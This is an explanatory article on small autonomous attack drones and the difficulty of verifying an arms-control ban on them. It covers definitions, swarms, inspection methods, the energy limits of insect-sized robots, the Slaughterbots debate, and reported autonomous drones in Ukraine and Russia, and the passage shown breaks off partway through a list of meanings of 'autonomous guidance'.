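# Small autonomous drones and the problem of verifying arms control

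## What are small autonomous weapons, and what does it mean to verify a treaty?

A small autonomous weapon is an uncrewed aircraft, at most about two metres across, that carries a warhead and, once activated, searches for targets, picks one and attacks without any further human decision. Many governments want a treaty against autonomous weapons of every size. Any such treaty would face an old problem of arms control, because a state that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have given it up too. Verifying a treaty means gathering and judging evidence on whether its parties are keeping it.

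### Size

No single standard sorts drones by size. Manufacturers, armies and civil regulators each have their own scheme, and most combine weight, range and altitude. *Survey of the Status of Small Armed and Unarmed Uninhabited Aircraft* (Pilch, Altmann and Suter, 2021) uses only dimensions: length, wingspan or rotor diameter, measured across all the rotors if there are several. It classes aircraft up to 20 cm across as "very small" (commonly called micro-drones) and those between 20 cm and 2 m as "small". The upper limit is 2 m because smaller aircraft typically have much less endurance, range and payload than larger ones.

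Micro-drones range from insect-sized machines with flapping wings, a few centimetres wide, to helicopters that fit in the palm of a hand. Armies use some of the palm-sized helicopters for scouting. Micro-drones hardly exist as weapons yet, and most types were still in research or development when Pilch and colleagues surveyed them.

The small class is the one in mass military use. Most of the cheap attack drones at the front in Ukraine belong to it. These are typically four-rotor machines less than half a metre across with an explosive charge tied on, and both sides build them by the million. The class also includes the Polish Warmate, a fixed-wing drone with a 1.4 m wingspan that circles over an area before it dives on a target. The long-range Shahed drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities are too big for the class, with a wingspan of about 2.5 m.

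### Autonomy

A weapon's size has no bearing on whether it is autonomous. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this as the standard view but object that it is too broad because it includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar, and even landmines. Their objection is reasonable, but the landmine example shows that autonomy in this sense requires no intelligence, since a landmine "selects" whoever steps on it.

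The definition also covers weapons that a person supervises. Military writers say a human is "out of the loop" when the weapon attacks entirely by itself, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* equates with full autonomy. They say a human is "on the loop" when an operator watches and can call off the attack. The weapon does not need the operator's approval, so it attacks unless someone stops it in time.

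In September 2026 the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons, agreed on similar wording. Lundgren and Wood report that the text covers any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and no involvement from its operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This test is awkward for an inspector because a drone that soldiers always fly by hand would still count if its software could find and attack a target without them.

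The chair also explained that a weapon falls outside the description only if a human has chosen a specific target or group of targets, rather than just a category. A drone told to attack any truck in a valley is autonomous because it selects the truck itself, but a drone sent against a particular column of trucks that the crew has picked out is not. A bill in the U.S. Congress makes much the same distinction. It calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets or specific groups that an operator has already selected, even if the weapon tracks and identifies them itself.

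Harpy, an old Israeli drone slightly too large for the small class, shows that a weapon can have a lot of autonomy without much sophistication. It can fly into an area where nobody knows the position of any target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes its method in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Harpy circles, listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar switches off, Harpy breaks off the attack.

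The physicist Jürgen Altmann, one of the three who surveyed small drones, wrote in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that autonomous weapons that search a region did not yet exist, apart from early models that may have been used in Libya and Ukraine. But Harpy is plainly such a weapon by the definitions above. The disagreement is probably about how general the search has to be. Harpy targets working radars, which are easier to find than a parked truck because they emit signals.

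### One attack, from search to strike

Before a small drone takes off to hunt for a rocket launcher along the edge of a wood, people have decided that rocket launchers are lawful targets, built the target profile that the software will compare with what the camera sees, and set how close a match has to be. They have probably also set an area and a time limit. Even a fully autonomous weapon depends on these choices, which is why Sari argues that target selection is a process rather than a single decision.

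After take-off the attack follows a sequence that military planners call find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

| Stage | What happens | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The camera picks up something that looks like a launcher | An operator watching the video, or software |
| Fix | The position of the object becomes clear | Either |
| Track | The camera stays on the object as it or the drone moves | Either, increasingly software |
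| Target | The choice falls on this object and no other | The operator of a remotely operated weapon; the software of an autonomous one |
| Engage | The drone dives and its charge explodes | An operator steering to the end, or software |
| Exploit and assess | A second drone looks at the damage, and the unit decides what to do next | Usually people |

Whether a weapon counts as remotely operated or autonomous depends on who acts at the "target" stage. If a person picks the object to attack, the weapon is not autonomous, even if software handles every other stage. Some drones in Ukraine work this way. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen and the drone flies the last stretch alone, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. A bystander watching the drone dive could not tell whether a person or software had picked the vehicle.

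Lawyers disagree about when a human must judge whether a strike is lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful. That is realistic only if the weapon's use is tightly limited, and Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, quote the limits the Red Cross wants on "duration, geographical scope, scale and situation". Sari replies that there is nothing yet to judge at activation, because knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't tell anyone whether the object under the camera is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van. If the weapon chooses its own target, only the weapon can make that identification, and only after launch.

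The dispute matters for verification because inspectors would have to check different things under each position. If a human must choose every target, they would have to check what happened at one moment during the flight, while a rule about area and duration would have them check settings entered before launch, a record of which might survive.

### Swarms and salvos

Many drones can be used together as a salvo or a swarm. In a salvo, they launch together and then fly with no contact between them. In a swarm, they share information and divide up the work after launch.

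If twenty drones attack ten trucks as a salvo, each drone searches the strip of ground that a planner assigned to it. Three of them may hit the same truck, and if a gunner shoots one down, no other drone searches its strip. In a swarm, a drone that finds a truck signals the others, which turn to other targets, and if a drone drops out, a neighbour takes over its strip. Neither arrangement determines whether a person or the drone decides to attack. Drones in a swarm can share out the searching and still need an operator's order for each strike, and the drones in a salvo can all be autonomous weapons.

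In *Defining the Swarm*, Haider and Schmidt (2022), two German officers writing for a NATO-affiliated centre on air power, sought a definition that the whole alliance could use. They defined a swarm by its appearance, as multiple vehicles in formation that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. They left out how the vehicles coordinate because an observer cannot tell whether they rely on collective intelligence or some other means of control. If the drones are far apart, the observer may not even know whether they are coordinating or just following preplanned routes. Haider and Schmidt advise treating any group that seems to operate together as a swarm unless there is proof to the contrary.

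That is sensible for an air-defence crew, but it would be nearly useless for a treaty that limited swarms. Hundreds of drones in a light show can form a dragon while each one follows a precomputed path. They look coordinated but may exchange no information. A state accused of breaking the treaty could say its attack drones work the same way, and nobody who had only watched them fly could show otherwise.

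### Checking a promise

Altmann argues that arms control needs verification because a party that secretly kept its weapons could attack a more honest one with fatal effect. Fear of this gives even a government that signed in good faith a motive to hide a reserve. Verification also matters for getting a treaty approved at home. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and in 1999 it rejected the ban on nuclear tests after a debate in which verifiability was a major point of contention. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext when they did not want to argue openly against arms control, so claims that an agreement can't be verified also need checking.

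Inspectors have to look for different things depending on which activities a treaty prohibits. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines prohibits their "use, stockpiling, production and transfer", according to the full title given in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025). In 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. These activities leave different traces. Development takes place in laboratories and on test ranges, though software can be developed on an ordinary computer. Production needs a factory and a supply of parts. Weapons in a state's possession sit in depots, and units train with them. A transfer crosses a border. Use happens in front of an enemy, who has every reason to collect the wreckage. If a treaty permits a weapon but limits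 its number or size, inspectors have to count or measure and need not prove that something is absent.

States have four main tools for verifying a treaty. A declaration is a party's own list of what it holds and where. In an on-site inspection, people visit the depot and compare its contents with the list. Neither is much use for finding weapons that were left off the list, so states also rely on national technical means and challenge inspections. National technical means is the diplomatic name for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence services. A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to any site that another party finds suspicious. The tools work best together, because a satellite photograph of an undeclared shed proves little until someone can look inside.

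The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, applied this kit to large weapons. It allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and set ceilings for armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The treaty defined a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and having a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that could turn through a full circle. States exchanged photographs of each type, along with the gun calibre and weight of their tanks. They declared how many they kept at each base, and inspectors came and counted. Tanks could still be counted when the treaty broke down over politics and territory. Russia withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it.

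Inspectors never find everything, and the usual standard for verification does not require them to. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, explained the standard to the Senate in 1988, during its debate on a treaty about medium-range missiles. He said verification is effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Thirty hidden tanks are insignificant compared with 20,000. A thousand would matter, but they would be hard to hide because they need sheds, fuel, crews and railway wagons.

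Inspectors are more likely to detect a violation that involves more sites. Suppose they choose sites at random and a fraction *f* of all sites hold forbidden weapons. After *n* visits, the chance that they have found at least one such site is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Thirty visits give a 79 per cent chance of discovery if one site in twenty holds forbidden weapons, but only 14 per cent if one in two hundred does. Inspectors will therefore probably catch a cheat who needs many sites but miss one who needs a single shed. Missing one shed is tolerable with tanks, because a single shed does not hold enough of them to win a war.

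Verification must work "in time" to guard against breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability. A method that gives the right answer too late does not meet this requirement. The TU Dortmund project on small armed aircraft judged possible methods by their chance of finding relevant violations, how much they would disturb civilian users, and how far they would intrude on the armed forces.

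Tank factories take years to build, and a tank is hard to mistake for anything else. But Altmann points out that the same small drone can attack under remote control or by itself. Only the control software differs, and the owner could replace it soon after inspectors left. A US national commission on artificial intelligence concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann thinks verification is possible, but only after an attack. The question is whether any check, before or after an attack, could reveal in time that a state was breaking a promise not to have or use small autonomous drones, and whether the promise would be worth making if none could.

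## How small can a useful autonomous drone be?

An inspector would have almost no chance of finding a weapon the size of a mosquito, so it matters for verification whether such a weapon could work. Laboratories in China and the United States have built flying robots not much bigger than that, but these fly for only seconds or minutes, mostly indoors. The palm-sized drones that armies buy for scouting are larger, about 15 cm long, mainly because of energy constraints.

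### The mosquito on Chinese television

In June 2025, CCTV-7, the military channel of China's state broadcaster, showed a student at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) holding a tiny winged robot between two fingers. The student said such robots suit "information reconnaissance and special missions on the battlefield". According to DroneXL, a drone news site, the robot has a stick-shaped body and two leaf-like wings, and the university also showed a four-winged version that takes commands from a smartphone.

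Reports of the robotic mosquito's size differ by a factor of about three. DroneXL gives 1.3 cm. TVB News' *China's National University of Defence Technology develops robotic mosquito* (2025), citing mainland media, gives a length of 2 cm and a weight of no more than 0.3 g. A newspaper headline listed in OECD's *China Develops AI-Enabled Mosquito-Sized Military Drone*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives 0.6 cm. The entry also describes the robot as navigating autonomously, but software generated that summary from news stories, and the smartphone is evidence against autonomy.

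Other reported details are just as uncertain. *Insect-Sized Microdrones* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2025) lists cameras, microphones and wings that beat 500 times a second. Newswav's *China unveils tiny spy drone that looks like a mosquito* traces the wingbeat figure to a Korean newspaper. To Vima's *China Develops a Fly-Sized Drone for Spying and Covert Ops* gives a flight time of one to three minutes without citing a source.

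The best evidence on whether the mosquito could fly unaided comes from other engineers at the same university. Their paper, *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* (Lu, Chen et al., October 2026), reports that no earlier flapping-wing craft under a gram had sustained stable flight without a cable. They would probably have known if a 0.3 g robot from their own university had done so sixteen months before. The mosquito could probably fly only on a wire, or for a moment, or not at all, although secrecy might explain the omission instead.

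### Flying robots of about a gram

Engineers can't simply shrink an ordinary drone. *Design, Characterization, and Liftoff of an Insect-Scale Soft Robotic Dragonfly* explains that, below a gram, electric motors deliver much less power for their weight and lose more of it to friction. Builders therefore flap the wings with materials that bend or stretch under a voltage. These materials typically need hundreds of volts, and a small lithium battery supplies about four. The electronics that raise the voltage are heavy for a robot this small, so most of these robots fly without a battery or electronics on board and get their power through a thin cable.

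Harvard's RoboBee shows how tightly weight and power constrain a very small drone. One version weighs 80 mg, and *Recent Advances in the Application of Piezoelectric Materials in Microrobotic Systems* describes drive electronics for it that weigh another 70 mg. In 2019 a Harvard team replaced the power cable with solar cells on a later version. *An Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Micro Aerial Vehicle Inspired by Tumblers* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version flew for 0.3 seconds under light three times as strong as the sun's.

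Recent progress at MIT has been in sensing and computing. Earlier insect-sized robots needed cameras around the room to track them and a desktop computer to keep them upright. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29 g robot that carries its own sensors and processor. Its flight package weighs 244 mg and includes a motion sensor, a rangefinder that points at the ground, a sensor that measures how fast the ground moves past, and a 7 mg processor. The robot used this package to hover for ten seconds, staying within about 2 cm of its target position. In another test, a person with a joystick guided it 1.2 m around obstacles and onto a sunflower in 30 seconds, though a desktop computer did the calculations for that flight.

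The MIT robot still drew its power through a wire. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 g, roughly doubling its weight and requiring a robot 15 to 35 per cent larger. The wings and muscles can run for much longer than these tests lasted. A similar soft-muscled robot has hovered for 1,000 seconds on external power, with cameras tracking it.

The NUDT engineers worked on power first. Their 2025 robot weighed 241 mg and hovered for more than 15 seconds. The paper's abstract calls that flight "untethered", but the body of the paper describes how the weight of the cables changed the hovering height. The 2026 robot weighs 984 mg, has a wingspan of 6.8 cm and flew without a cable for more than 240 seconds on its own battery. In another test it climbed past 10 m, limited by the laboratory ceiling and the range of its Bluetooth link.

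That is an advance, but the craft can do very little. It measures its height but nothing else about its surroundings. With height control switched on, the battery lasts about 125 seconds. A light cylinder on top keeps the craft upright, much as feathers stabilize a shuttlecock. All four wing actuators receive the same electrical signal, which saves weight but means the craft cannot steer. It can only go up and down, and it turns slowly as it hovers.

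Neither MIT's robot, which can steer, nor NUDT's, which carries its own battery, can do both. The smallest flying robot that Hsiao and colleagues could find with all its sensing and computing on board was an 18 g quadcopter, about fourteen times the weight of their own robot. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) describes a flapping craft in the same weight range that balances using onboard electronics.

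### The Black Hornet

The Black Hornet 4, a helicopter about 15 cm long that Teledyne FLIR develops in Norway, is the smallest drone discussed here that soldiers use. The manufacturer lists a weight of about 70 g, a flight time of more than half an hour, and both daylight and thermal cameras. DroneXL reports a radio range of up to 2 km. The drone is an unarmed scout, and a soldier watches its video on a handheld screen.

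The Black Hornet's half-hour flight time is exceptional for such a light drone. Drones below 100 g usually fly for only a couple of minutes, according to *Energy efficient perching and takeoff of a miniature rotorcraft*. The Black Hornet probably lasts longer partly because it has one large main rotor, while most drones have four small ones.

| Craft | Mass | Longest flight | Range | Sensors | Power on board? | Computing on board? | Status |
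|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT mosquito, 2025 | 0.3 g (reported) | Unknown; 1–3 min reported | Unknown | Camera and microphone reported | Unknown | Unknown | Shown on television |
| Harvard RoboBee | 0.08 g without electronics | 0.3 s without a cable | None to speak of | None in the solar-powered flight | Solar cells, in a later version | No | Laboratory |
| NUDT battery craft, 2026 | 0.98 g | 4 min | Over 10 m upwards; cannot steer | Height | Yes | Yes | Laboratory |
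| MIT robot, 2026 | 1.29 g | 30 s | 1.2 m flown | Motion, height, ground speed | No | Yes | Laboratory |
| Black Hornet 4 | About 70 g | Over 30 min | 2 km | Daylight and thermal cameras | Yes | Yes | In service |

### Why small craft run out of energy

A hovering craft stays up by pushing air downwards. Suppose its rotor or wings sweep an area *A* and draw air of density *ρ* through it at speed *v*. The air ends up moving at 2*v* below the craft, and the upward force is 2*ρAv*², which has to equal the craft's weight *mg*. Power is force times speed, so the least power that can keep the craft up is

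P = (mg)^1.5 / √(2ρA)

A larger area lowers the bill, because pushing a lot of air slowly takes less energy than pushing a little air fast.

The formula works well for ordinary drones once someone has measured their losses. For *Drone flight data reveal energy and greenhouse gas emissions savings* (2022), Rodrigues, Patrikar and colleagues flew a quadcopter 188 times with different loads and speeds. They fitted a model based on the formula to 120 flights and used it to predict the energy use of the other 68, with an average error of 2.1 per cent. If the drone had its standard 13-inch propellers, their results imply it used roughly twice the ideal power.

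In theory, a smaller drone needs less power per gram to hover. A drone one tenth as long, with the same proportions, has a thousandth of the mass, and its rotors sweep a hundredth of the area. Its ideal hovering power is lower by a factor of about 3,200, so each gram needs about a third as much power.

The Chinese mosquito drone reportedly weighs 0.3 g, or 0.0029 newtons. If a craft of that weight has wings that sweep a disc of 1 cm radius, the disc covers 0.00031 square metres, and the formula gives an ideal hovering power of about 6 milliwatts (mW) in air of 1.2 kg per cubic metre. If a third of the craft, 0.1 g, is a battery storing 200 watt-hours per kilogram, it holds 20 milliwatt-hours, enough for over three hours at that power. But if only 5 per cent of the battery's energy does the ideal work of hovering, the flight lasts about ten minutes.

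Even an efficiency of 5 per cent seems optimistic. The NUDT battery craft draws 400 mW but would ideally need only about 10 mW, assuming its wings act on air across the whole 6.8 cm circle they span, so its efficiency is 2.5 per cent. More than half of the 400 mW is lost in the electronics that raise the battery's 3.7 volts to the 210 volts the actuators need, and the actuators and wings waste most of the rest. Small wings are inefficient because air's viscosity has a greater effect at that size, causing more drag for the same lift.

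Tiny batteries also perform worse than large ones. The NUDT battery weighs 350 mg and holds 37 milliwatt-hours, or about 106 watt-hours per kilogram. It has to release all that energy within five minutes, and Lu and colleagues say that heat and discharge rate limit flight time. With this battery and efficiency, the 0.3 g craft would stay up for just under three minutes. The figure of one to three minutes that *To Vima* gives without a source is therefore at least plausible.

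The calculation leaves only 0.2 g for everything except the battery. NUDT's electronics alone weigh 173 mg, and MIT's sensors and processor weigh 244 mg, so neither package would leave room for a body and wings. The Chinese battery would also run flat in about a minute in MIT's robot, even if it weighed nothing, because the robot's muscles draw 2.04 watts.

### Wind, sight and radio

In the worked example, air passes through the wings at about 2 metres per second, or 7 km/h, the speed of a light breeze outdoors. The NUDT engineers tested their 2025 robot with a fan, and it recovered within a second from gusts of up to 2.6 km/h, half of walking pace. MIT's robot reached 68 cm per second in its tests, about 2.5 km/h. Even at that speed, a headwind that barely moves leaves would push it backwards. A craft flying this fast would cover about 160 m in still air during the four minutes the NUDT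 battery lasts, so somebody would have to bring it close to its target first.

A drone that lands on a wall or a branch can watch for much longer than it can hover. It still needs a camera to watch and recognition software to choose a target. MIT's robot has sensors for its own motion and its distance from the ground, but no camera that could identify anything. Hsiao and colleagues want to add one later. They think the existing processor could run a simple route planner, since flight control uses only a quarter of one of its two cores.

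They may well be right, because longer flights depend on better batteries, actuators and power electronics, which improve more slowly than software. The MIT robot's sensors and computing together use 120 mW, about 6 per cent of what its muscles use. Better AI would make the robot cleverer, but it would still have to land after a minute or two.

Radio is another load that a tiny drone can hardly carry. A spy drone has to send its pictures back or return with them, but an attack drone that picks its own target does not have to send anything once it is flying, so autonomy removes that load.

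The smallest useful autonomous drones today therefore weigh tens of grams, if useful means able to cross a street in a breeze and recognise what is there. That weight will probably fall. NUDT went from flying for 15 seconds on a cable to flying for four minutes on a battery in little over a year. A robot of two or three grams that steers itself around a room may not be far off, though a mosquito-sized one that can hunt outdoors is much further away.

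### The "Slaughterbots" dispute

Palm-sized killer drones entered the treaty debate through a film. In November 2017 the campaign group Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute drama in which drones use face recognition to find and kill people. An audience at the CCW talks in Geneva saw it that month. In the film, an executive boasts that a $25 million order of drones could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell says the film shows "the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have".

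The drones on screen were computer effects, but they are closer in size to the Black Hornet than to the mosquito, and the physics of hovering does not rule them out.

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied within weeks in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), calling the film "very much science fiction". He disputed four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes from his article: that governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He did not dispute that someone could build the drones, but he pointed out that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also thought a ban would do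 nothing about terrorists, who could already make crude autonomous weapons out of hobby drones.

Russell and three co-authors answered in January 2018, and *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints much of what they wrote. They argued that a remotely operated drone needs a pilot, which limits how many an attacker can use at once. Without pilots, a few people could launch any number, which they called "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". They expected an arms race to make the drones cheaper than assault rifles, within reach of a group like Islamic State with its estimated budget of $2 billion. They also recalled that British countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective after 40,000 bomber sorties in the Blitz.

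Their main example of a lethal "micro-drone" already in mass production was the American Switchblade, whose 60 cm wingspan is three times the limit for a micro-drone in the survey by Pilch and colleagues. This weakens the film more than it weakens the argument, since one person could launch a thousand drones even if each were too large to fit in a palm.

Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, then conceded part of the argument. Non-state groups had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 home-made drones, and he expected more such attacks, with larger scale and more autonomy, including swarming. He still thought such groups were unlikely to attack on a scale that would count as mass destruction.

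Nearly nine years later, Russell's side has been closer to right about production, since cheap attack drones have spread much as it feared. Armies now buy them by the million, and Choussat (2026) puts the price of one at about $500. But these drones are larger than the micro-drones in the film, and most still depend on a human operator. Governments have not mass-produced lethal micro-drones, so Scharre has been right about that weapon.

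Scharre correctly predicted that defences would come, but he was too confident about how well they would work. Choussat lists jamming, microwave weapons, guns, interceptor drones and nets similar to chicken wire, and says the damage drones do today comes from the few that get past these defences. But a defender has to notice the drone first. In Scientific American's *Drone-on-Drone Combat in Ukraine Marks a New Era of Aerial Warfare*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps explains that air defences tuned to detect such small objects will "pick up every bird that flies by". Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have also made jamming less useful, and a fully autonomous drone would have no control link to jam.

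The claim about mass destruction remains untested. Choussat argues that most of the technology in the film now exists. A reader of *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* objected that an attacker who wants to kill everyone in an area has simpler means, and that the hard part is telling fighters from the civilians around them. This is a fair objection to drones as a substitute for bombs or gas, but it applies less to the film's attackers, who choose their victims by face.

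No terrorist group is known to have launched an autonomous attack on a scale close to the film's, but *Moving Targets*, from the CTC at West Point, warns that extremist groups could adopt the consumer drones that both armies have turned into weapons in Ukraine. Scharre's point about hobby drones has held up best, and it also poses the most difficulty for a treaty. The drones that now matter most are tens of centimetres across and built largely from parts that anyone can buy.

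## How far have drone swarms come?

The combat swarms that soldiers and companies have described are small. A typical one in Ukraine has three drones, and a person most likely approves the target. Test swarms passed a hundred drones in 2016, but on ranges with no enemy. Russia has probably used drones that pick their own targets in combat, and that matters more for a ban on autonomous weapons than how many drones fly together.

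### Ukraine's three-drone attacks

The best-documented combat swarms run on software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a night attack in which three drones using this software struck a Russian position. The operator gives the drones an area to search. One drone scouts the area, identifies a target and plots a route. The others then fly in and choose when to release their bombs. The drones coordinate the order of attack and change the plan if a battery runs low. The bombers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench.

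Cherevko writes that the operator "commands the drones to attack once the target is located", which could mean two things. The operator may wait for the scout to find something and then give the order, in which case a person chooses the target. Or the operator may give a standing order at the start, in which case software chooses the target and the swarm is an autonomous weapon. Later statements from the company suggest the first reading.

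One Ukrainian officer said his unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times by September 2025, usually with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight together. Swarmer had tested the software with 25 drones and was preparing to test it with 100. The software cut the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. A three-drone attack therefore still took one person per drone, far more than in the scenario Russell warned about, in which a handful of people launch thousands.

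Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's founder, said in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* that front-line troops had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software. It would take hundreds of units with that officer's record to reach 70,000. The total probably includes every mission that used any part of the software, and it's poor evidence of how often swarms attack.

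By May 2026 many Ukrainian soldiers had yet to see a drone swarm. Malay Mail's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, an AFP report from a drone conference in Lviv, quotes the army's deputy commander-in-chief, Andrii Lebedenko, saying that swarm projects were "not large-scale, but they're growing" and that mass deployment was possible in the coming years. Danylo Tsvok, who heads a military AI centre called A1, said swarms were being tested and that there was a lot he could not discuss. Ukraine's defence ministry set up A1 in April 2026 with British support, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company builds autonomy for all kinds of drones, called swarms "totally overhyped".

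Azhnyuk has a commercial reason to play swarms down, and Swarmer, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange in 2026, has one to play them up. Lebedenko and Tsvok are probably more reliable, since they are cautious even though Ukraine would like Russia to believe that its swarms are ready. Their caution is consistent with Swarmer's combat record, because three drones that share out a task count as a swarm by the definition used here, while the conference was interested in swarms of hundreds.

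Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that the company's early swarm technology had been used in combat since April 2024. He said that either the drones fly themselves to an area and human pilots take over for the attack, or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Fink said the company did not trust the technology to decide "what's a valid target".

In June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten drones had killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 with no human involved in the decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts his claim that the drones went into a "Terminator mode", cut their communications link, searched with onboard AI and struck. The article calls this potentially the first publicly reported case of its kind, although UN investigators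 had raised a similar possibility about Libya in 2020. The claim rests on one developer's word, two years after the event. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it fields no such system. If the drones also stopped exchanging data with one another, the attack was a salvo rather than a swarm.

### Russia's V2U

Scepticism about Russian drone autonomy was still easy to defend in mid-2025, when *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop drones with AI. Ten months later, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

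The V2U is a battery-powered attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and a range of 40 to 60 km. The best evidence about its autonomy comes from wreckage. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so an operator could not have sent them orders after launch.

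A drone without a radio doesn't necessarily choose its own targets, because it could be flying to fixed coordinates. But the V2U also carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for running neural networks, and reportedly uses it to run YOLOv5, a widely available program that finds objects in images. There would be little reason to put that program on a drone that only had to reach fixed coordinates. Bondar writes that the software picks out vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and motion, without classifying them by type, which is a little odd because developers normally train YOLOv5 to label what it finds. Either way, the V2U is probably an autonomous weapon, and its users decide only where to send it and what to train it on.

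The evidence that V2Us form swarms is weaker. They fly in groups of six or seven at staggered heights, and Bondar suggests that each drone uses its camera to track the others by distinctive markings on their wings. When air defences shoot one down, the rest reportedly scatter and regroup. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly detected a crowd of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked together.

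Bondar treats the May incident as a sign of group decision-making, but the V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a person could have redirected those seven drones. Bondar rightly calls the wing-marking theory an inference that nobody can confirm.

### Cheaper and grander Russian projects

Kronshtadt, a Russian drone maker, has spent years promoting a proper swarm. In 2021 it presented Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones. The drones would trade tasks in flight and take over for any that were lost, while the operator would plan the mission and designate targets. Grom was still in development in 2024, and in 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Bondar found no public evidence of such swarms in service, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen them. Russia readily tries half-finished weapons in combat,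 so these swarms probably don't exist outside presentations.

The Lancet, an attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers, has AI that helps it home in on a target. Usually, a reconnaissance drone first sends video to a ground station, where people select the target and pass its coordinates to the Lancet. One Lancet operator described switching on an AI feature for the last stretch of the flight, after a person had chosen the target.

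The Molniya matters more for arms control. Volunteers designed it in garages, using foam, plywood and commercial electronics, and the Russian state then paid for mass production. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version has simple homing, which lets the drone follow a contrasting shape in the camera image after the operator locks on to it, so a person still chooses the target.

That may be changing. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on military technology, reported a Molniya attack without a pilot in July 2026 (Lenta.ru, *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота*, 2026). By September he was describing Molniyas that use AI to search for and strike targets (Lenta.ru, *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ*, 2026). Both claims come from one official on the side under attack. They are plausible because the V2U already had the necessary software,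 but the physical evidence for the V2U is much better.

### The December attacks on Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones in daylight, nearly all of them at Kyiv. Heins (2026), in *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old*, reports ten dead and 59 injured, with damage to the National Opera and the German embassy. Most appeared to be Geran-5 drones. Ukrainian military intelligence classes the upgraded version as a miniature cruise missile that reaches 1,000 km/h, according to NV's *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile* (2026). Geran-5s are not small drones, but they matter here because their guidance also fits on much cheaper aircraft.

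Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that the drones used an autonomous guidance system. "Autonomous guidance" can mean at least three things, which Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) usefully separates:

- The drone finds its way without satellites, by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground.
- The drone homes in on an object that an operator has selected, even if the object moves.
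- The drone searches an area, classifies what it finds and chooses what to attack.

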